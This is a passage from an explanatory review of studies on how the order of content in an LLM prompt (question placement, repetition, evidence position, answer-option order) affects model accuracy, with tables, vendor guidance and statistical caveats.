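Putting the material first also has a drawback, because the model processes the material before it has seen the question. If the user repeats the entire prompt, the model can use all of the first copy while processing the second, whether the question or the material comes first.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven commercial models from early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They instructed the models not to reason and compared giving the prompt once with giving it twice in 70 combinations of model and test. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 combinations and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, only about seven of the 70 would pass it by chance, split between gains and losses.

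The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question than after it, as one would expect if reading order matters. The most extreme result came from a task that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the benefit, in which the model had to give the 25th name from a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got this right 21% of the time with a single prompt and 97% with a doubled one. The single prompt already ended with the question, so putting it there was not enough. The model needed to read the list again after learning which name to find.

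Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the gains didn't come from length alone. Repetition doubles the length of the input, but it slowed only the Claude models, and only on very long prompts.

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. They point out that reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt, so the model already does some of the repetition itself. The technique is therefore less relevant to many current models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, users can't switch off reasoning in models such as Claude Opus 5.5, although these models still answer easy queries directly.

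An earlier experiment found no benefit from repeating only the question. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on prompts that included the question one, three or five times. None of the differences on three sets of reading questions was statistically significant. The largest was a 6-point gain for Llama 3.1 when the prompt contained no passage.

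The two results are compatible. In the standard prompts of Shaier and colleagues, the passage already came before the question, so the model could use the whole passage when processing even a single copy of the question. Extra copies of the question did not repeat the passage. Their questions also had no answer options that could be misplaced.

One test put the question both before and after the passage. This should have helped, since the model could process the passage with the question already in context, yet it did no better than with the question only at the end. On HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several places, GPT-4o-mini scored 56% with the question in both places and 58% with it only at the end. Having the question first may matter less for finding a stated fact than for counting through a list. The test was also not very sensitive, because with 500 questions per dataset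 it could easily miss a gain of two or three points, and several models already scored above 95% on SQuAD.

### A task in the middle of a long prompt

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) moved a complete task instead of separating a question from its passage. The researchers put a school mathematics problem either at the end or in the middle of a prompt with about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated text from Wikipedia and the news.

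The table shows accuracy at the longest length, first with the problem at the end and then with it in the middle. Zhang and colleagues tested the unrelated text only on the five older models, which are listed first.

| Model | Solved problems | Unsolved problems | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 → 0 | 92 → 4 | 90 → 58 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 → 8 | 98 → 4 | 98 → 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 → 56 | 82 → 34 | 86 → 72 |
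| Kimi k2.5 | 98 → 92 | 96 → 60 | 98 → 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 76 | 98 → 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 → 68 | 84 → 30 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 82 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 → 96 | 98 → 64 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 50 | – |

Each figure comes from 50 problems, so its standard error can be as large as 7 points, but many of the drops are far larger. On solved problems, three of the four newer models did about equally well in both places, but on unsolved problems all nine models did worse in the middle.

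When the task was in the middle of the prompt, 76% of the five older models' errors matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when the task was at the end. For Qwen with 8,000 tokens of solved problems, every error matched the answer to the last filler problem. This looks like the recency bias that "Calibrate Before Use" described in 2021.

One objection to the test with unsolved problems is that when a prompt contains dozens of unanswered questions, it may be unclear which one the model should answer, and the last one is a reasonable guess. Zhang and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't fully separate this kind of interference from an effect of position.

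The results suggest that ambiguity explains much of the drop. When the surrounding text was unrelated, the target was the only problem, and three of the five older models did equally well in both places. Among solved problems, the target was the only one without an answer, and most of the newer models found it. Including the target twice in the middle also helped, although neither copy was near the end. With 8,000 tokens of unsolved problems, this raised Kimi k2.5's score from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash's from 22% to 70%, perhaps because the repeated problem stood out.

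But ambiguity can't explain everything. Qwen lost about 30 points in unrelated text at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The result held when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a different random seed.

Adding a copy of the task at the end worked best. At 8,000 tokens, it brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy with the task only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, with solved problems as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 recovered almost completely. Qwen reached 84% instead of 94%, and GLM-4.7-FlashX 78% instead of 90%. Those gaps are five or six problems out of 50, which could be chance. The recovery doesn't show why putting the task in the middle hurt accuracy, because a copy at the end is both closer to the answer and easier to identify as the question to answer.

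Both explanations lead to the same advice for prompt writers. An email thread or a set of support tickets may be full of unanswered questions, so the actual request is safest after them. Zhang and colleagues compared only the middle and the end, so their experiment doesn't show whether the start would work as well as the end.

### What the vendors recommend

In its guide, Anthropic advises users with more than about 20,000 tokens of material to put long documents near the top of the prompt, above the query, instructions and examples. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote there that putting the query last had improved response quality by up to 30% in tests, especially for prompts with several complex documents. The guide doesn't describe the tests, define response quality or specify whether 30% means percentage points or a relative gain.

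The claim is older than the models the guide now covers. Willison (2024), in *Long context prompting tips*, quoted the same sentence from Anthropic's documentation in August 2024. The claimed figure is plausible, since the average relative improvement in Ok and Lee's tests was 27%, but those tests used much smaller models and much shorter passages.

*Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (Anthropic, 2023) reports detailed results for documents of 70,000 to 95,000 tokens. The experiments varied the number of examples, whether Claude extracted quotes first, and the position of the relevant passage. The study recommends putting instructions at the end, but it didn't test different positions for instructions or queries.

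OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* instead recommends placing instructions both before and after long material, and reports that this worked better than either place alone. If the instructions appear only once, it recommends putting them before the material. The guide gives no figures for these comparisons.

Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between instructions and questions. An instruction such as "list every payment deadline" specifies what to look for, which is a reason to give it early. But one of OpenAI's sample prompts also puts the user's question above the documents, and ends with an instruction to think step by step about which documents are needed. The model therefore reasons after reading both the question and the documents, which may avoid much of the loss that Ok and Lee found.

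The advice applies to GPT-4.1, a model without built-in reasoning, and may not carry over to OpenAI's newer models. In the closest published test, Shaier and colleagues found no benefit from putting the question at both ends. They used other models and much shorter texts, though, so their result doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

Google's *Prompt design strategies* says that the order of a prompt's content can sometimes affect the response and suggests trying several orders. It gives three examples, one of which starts with the input, but doesn't recommend a particular order or include test results. Google seems to give more specific advice for its newer models. According to Tabbit's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a third-party page of prompt templates, Google's guide to Gemini 3 recommends putting the question after long material and introducing the question with a short phrase that refers back to the material.

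None of this guidance includes enough data for developers to judge how large the effect would be on their own task. Trying both orders takes little effort, and about 200 questions would be enough to clearly show a difference of 15 points, like the average in Ok and Lee's tests.

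## Where in a prompt is evidence used best?

Most tests keep the question at the end of the prompt and move the passage that answers it. Models usually do better with the passage at the end than in the middle. Whether they also do better with it at the end than at the start depends on the model, and in several current models position makes almost no difference.

### The 2023 test

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages followed by a question. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search program had ranked as relevant to the question. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer and asked 2,655 questions at each position. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages (about 3,000 tokens).

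| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

The standard error is about one point. Most of these rows form a U when graphed, with higher scores at both ends than in the middle. Liu and colleagues call the rise at the end "recency bias", although it is an advantage for evidence placed late in the prompt.

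In these results, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LongChat did 13 to 14 points better with the passage first than last. Claude did equally well with both, and only MPT did slightly better with it last, so the last place is not always best. With the passage in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than the 56.1% it scored from memory with no passages.

Search engines list the best result first, so models may have learned to favor early passages. To check this, the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer was in the first passage and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but the curve was still U-shaped. It was also U-shaped when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although all the models scored higher. Neither check rules out that models tend to copy from the first or last passage,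 which would also raise accuracy when the answer is there.

In a second task, the models had to find a random identifier in a list and return the one paired with it. Claude was almost perfect, but other models again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. The long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position in a list of 300 pairs. Giving the identifier both before and after the list raised this to 100%, but giving the question both before and after the passages barely changed the results in the earlier task.

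### Twenty documents in 2026

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-document test on current models, with 500 questions in each of four languages. As before, the document containing the answer was in one of five positions. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the best and worst positions with reasoning switched off.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
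|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in 2023 was 22 points. Part of the improvement may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues chose distractors at random instead of searching for misleading ones.

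A gap of two points could be entirely due to chance. With separate questions for each of five equally good places, the average gap would be about 2.3 standard errors, or 4.2 points at 80% accuracy. With the same questions in every place, as here, it is smaller and depends on the share d of the n questions on which two places give different results:

average chance gap ≈ 2.3 × √( d / 2n )

If moving the document changes the result for 10% of 500 questions, the gap expected from chance alone is 2.3 points, slightly more than the 2.1 points measured for GPT-5.2. The 6.8-point gap for Qwen3-1.7B is probably a real effect. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty, unless moving the document between two places changed the result for more than about 30% of the questions.

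The number of questions is slightly uncertain. With 500 questions scored right or wrong, every gap must be a multiple of 0.2 points, so a gap of 3.5 points is impossible. Most of the published gaps would fit 600 questions, and using that number instead would hardly change the estimate.

Li and colleagues report that most models still did better with the document at either end than in the middle. They give the scores for each position only in graphs and treat the two ends together, so their published gaps don't show how often the end beats the start.

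### Moving the correct option

The same study includes a companion test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The researchers put the correct answer at option A for every question, then at B, C and D. These are the gaps between the best and worst options:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, 5 demonstrations | Step by step | Step by step, 5 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
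| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

With so many questions, chance would produce an average gap of only about 0.7 points, so nearly all of these gaps are real. But they are better evidence of label bias than of how well models use information. Suppose a model can answer 70% of the questions correctly wherever the correct option appears, and picks A for the rest. It would score 100% when A is always correct and 70% otherwise, even though it processes all four options equally well.

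Models generally did best when the correct answer was the first option, the opposite of what recency bias would produce. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for long documents, also found that models favour A and B over C and D when they are unsure.

When prompts had no demonstrations, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap from 8.0 to 3.5 points. The gap shrank for six of the eight models, stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and grew for DeepSeek-V3.2. Demonstrations with direct answers made the gap much larger for some models. With these demonstrations, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that uneven labels among the demonstrations may contribute, which would be majority label bias.

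### Short prompts

In a prompt of a few thousand tokens, whether evidence comes at the start or the end seems to matter little. Shamay (2026), in *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, asked models to rate, from 0 to 3, the importance of ten emails, chats and meeting transcripts from one person's working week. Half the items were important, and Shamay placed these at the start, in the middle, at the end or scattered through prompts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens.

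Shamay found that accuracy across 11 model configurations was 0.022 higher with the important items at the end than at the start. Accuracy was measured as agreement with a human's ratings of those items, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference could be due to chance, because the p-value was 0.033 on its own and 0.098 after correction for five comparisons. Shamay also found no loss of accuracy with the items in the middle. Replacing half of a set of important items with unimportant ones raised accuracy by 0.077, a larger effect.

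Individual models differed widely from the average. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 0.125 from late placement (p = 0.0004), which would remain significant after correcting for all 11 configurations. GPT-5.4 gained 0.070, GPT-4o showed no difference, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.065, though that loss could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's gain may not mean that it understood late items better. The measure covers only important items, so a model could agree better with the human simply by rating everything near the end more highly.

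Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, ran a small but cleaner test. Models sorted 48 workplace messages, divided equally among four types of argument. The types had invented names such as "tomil" and "varek", so the models needed the definitions to know what they meant. Lin used filler text to put the definitions at the start or the end of the system prompt.

| Model | Start | End |
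|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 93.8 | 90.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.1 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 78.8 | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning | 99.2 | 98.3 |

Four other configurations scored 100% in both places. The largest difference was 5 points, which equals between two and three of the 48 messages. Each model classified the messages five times, but repeating the same messages doesn't make the sample larger.

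Moving the definitions from the system prompt to the user's message, which comes later, had a larger effect. GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 91.3% to 68.3% and GPT-4.1 from 89.6% to 74.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 52.5% to 58.8%. A later position can therefore be much worse, though position may not explain the whole change, because models may treat a developer's instructions differently from a user's text.

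### From 2,000 to 64,000 tokens

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. They placed the evidence at 11 depths in prompts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and filled the rest with text from an encyclopaedia article about llamas. Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was at the start or end of the prompt than when it was in between.

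The table shows results for three of the models on FEVEROUS, a set of 4,000 claims. Each figure is the lowest accuracy at that depth across four prompt lengths.

| Model | No evidence | Start | 10% | Middle | 90% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 69 | 52 | 52 | 54 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 80 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 83 | 81 | 71 | 71 | 79 |

In these worst cases, none of the three models did better with evidence at the end than at the start. Evidence helped Qwen2.5-7B only at the very start or very end. A tenth of the way in from either end, its accuracy was already lower than with no evidence, so putting evidence near the end may not be enough.

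Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, seems to show a far stronger late-position advantage. Xia measured how much of the benefit of evidence survives in a long prompt:

recovery = (score with full prompt − score without evidence) / (score with evidence alone − score without evidence)

A value of 1 means that the surrounding text does no harm. At 32,000 tokens, the models recovered little unless the evidence was in the last tenth of the prompt. These are the averages over ten evenly spaced positions:

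| Prompt length | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 8,000 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 16,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Truncation would explain this pattern more simply. If the software had cut every prompt to its last 5,000 tokens, the evidence would have survived in 63% of the 8,000-token prompts, 31% of the 16,000-token ones and 16% of the longest. All three models recovered the evidence at almost exactly these rates, and it would be a strange coincidence if models from two companies shared the same limit. Xia left 32,000-token prompts out of the main comparison because they risked truncation, but the pattern already begins at 8,000 tokens. Until someone rules out truncation, these figures are poor evidence about where models use information best.

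Further training can reduce a model's weakness with facts in the middle of a prompt. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B as it was trained on long texts. In prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model at first gave the correct answer the lowest probability when the needed fact was 30% to 80% of the way through. This difference shrank substantially with more training.

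### At 100,000 tokens and more

*HELMET* (2024) tested models at up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best with text near the end of the prompt. On long inputs, many did better with a fact in the middle than at the start, so their results no longer formed a U-shaped curve.

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. They inserted a paragraph of invented facts into novels by Balzac, at ten depths and ten lengths, and asked 30 questions after the text. Some questions were about stated facts, some required inferences, and some had no answer in the text. The table shows accuracy on stated facts.

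| Model | Longest prompt | All lengths | Longest only | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4 | 99.0 | Almost none |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4 | 99.0 | Almost none |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4 | 89.0 | Falls to about 80% halfway through |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7 | 68.0 | U-shaped |

An average of 99% over ten depths means that no single depth can be below 90%, so no position could have had much of an advantage for Gemini and DeepSeek, even in their longest prompts. Position affected Claude Haiku 4.5 most on questions that required inference, where accuracy fell to nearly 50% in the middle of the prompt and recovered towards the end.

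The instructions changed the effect of position. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini not to make anything up, its accuracy on the longest prompts fell from 89% to 72%. It often refused to answer when the facts were in the middle or later parts of a long prompt.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through prompts of the maximum length. GPT-5 mini found all ten when most were near the two ends and none when they clustered around the middle. The researchers calculate a probability of about one in 100,000 for this difference, but their calculation treats the ten answers as independent. All ten came from a single reply, so one refusal or formatting failure could have reduced the score to zero.

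The kind of fact matters too. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) asked Claude to look up drug test results, each identified by its unique combination of drug, target and test. Accuracy did not dip for results in the middle of the prompt, even when the prompt filled 97.5% of the context window (the maximum amount of text the model can take). A unique identifier leaves little doubt about which record the question refers to, whereas several passages in an ordinary document may seem relevant.

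### Separating length, distractors and position

Adding documents to a prompt makes it longer, but it also adds distractors and moves some of the evidence further from the question. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo's long-context version with three numbers of passages, which helps to separate these effects:

| Passages | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
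| 20 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 63.1 |
| 30 | 73.4 | 50.9 | 63.7 |

Tripling the number of passages reduced accuracy by 10 points when the answer was in the middle and by 3.5 points when it came first, but didn't reduce it when the answer came last. So neither length nor the number of distractors was enough by itself to cause a large loss. Accuracy fell most when there were distractors on both sides of the answer.

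Comparing the same position in prompts of different lengths would be misleading. With the evidence in the tenth passage, accuracy was 62.5% in a list of ten, 54.1% in a list of 20 and 50.5% in a list of 30. The evidence stayed the same distance from the start, but the longer lists put it further from the question and added more distractors.

Shortening a prompt can also confound the effects, because the cut may remove the evidence. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) cut prompts to a quarter of their length, either by removing the middle or by removing only irrelevant text. On BABILong, which hides short logic puzzles in long novels, GPT-5.5 fell from 92.1% to 30.8% when the middle was removed, but rose from 93.3% to 95.0% when only irrelevant text was removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 33.3% to 15.8% with the middle removed and rose from 32.5% to 42.9% with only irrelevant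 text removed.

Removing the middle deleted some of the puzzle's facts in over 99% of cases, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the effect of length. Removing distractors helped the weaker models, though not in every task. On a test that required repeating an earlier reply from a long conversation, Sonnet lost 11 points even when Arjmandi kept the relevant turns.

### When does a late-position advantage appear?

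The table sorts the tests by prompt length and compares the end with each of the other places.

| Prompt length, tokens | Source | Better than the start? | Better than the middle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000–3,000 | Shamay | Not clearly | No difference found |
| About 3,000 | Liu and colleagues | Slightly, in one of four models | In three of four models |
| 2,000–16,000 | Bernardelle and colleagues | Not in general | Usually |
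| Up to 128,000, older models | *HELMET* | Usually | Usually |
| Up to 128,000–1,000,000 | Ebrahimzadeh and Salili | Not in Gemini or DeepSeek | In GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 |

There is no steady trend with length. Prompt length relative to the texts a model trained on may matter more. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained tiny models on sequences of 96 tokens. At that length, the models recalled facts better from the start, by 10.9 points in the standard design. At 768 tokens, the same design scored about 21% for facts in the first tenth of the prompt and 42% for facts in the last tenth. If large models behave similarly, a late-position advantage would be most likely when prompts are longer than the texts the model trained on. Nobody has shown this for the models in the table.

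Smaller models are more sensitive to the position of evidence, but they don't always use it best at the end. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did best with late passages, while the 13- and 70-billion versions did better with passages at the start or end than in the middle. In *LongCrafter* (2026), models with 7 to 8 billion parameters became less accurate as the document containing the answer moved later among 20, and one fell to about 40%. Training on questions that required linking evidence across long texts made accuracy almost perfect at every position. In the 2026 test with English documents, the accuracy gap between positions shrank from 6.8 points for the smallest Qwen3 model to 2.3 for the 30-billion version. It didn't shrink further in larger models, perhaps because the remaining gap was mostly chance.

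With reasoning on, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 varied less with the position of the evidence in the 20-document test. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which reasoning improved V3.2's answers. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and had missed the most relevant document in 18. The researchers found no clear reason for the improvement on the other 22.

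Even with reasoning, a model may give evidence more weight because of where it appears in the prompt. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at four positions among ten. Qwen3 changed its stated belief more when the evidence came first, with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, the effect was 0.69 decibels, which changes the odds by about 17%, enough to move a belief from 50% to 54%. This measures how strongly the evidence affects the model, not whether the model judges it correctly.

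Results in English don't reliably carry over to other languages. In the document test, both DeepSeek models had gaps of over 6 points in Arabic and under 3 in English, while GPT-5.2's gap was smaller in Arabic than in English. The multiple-choice test showed larger differences, even with step-by-step prompting. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. The other languages had only 1,425 questions each, which raises the gap expected by chance to about 2 points, far too little to explain these results.

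Those gaps don't show which end of the prompt did better, but *MGAL* does for one multilingual task. Models had to restore missing sentences in a long document, and they left the most blanks unfilled near the beginning and fewer towards the end.
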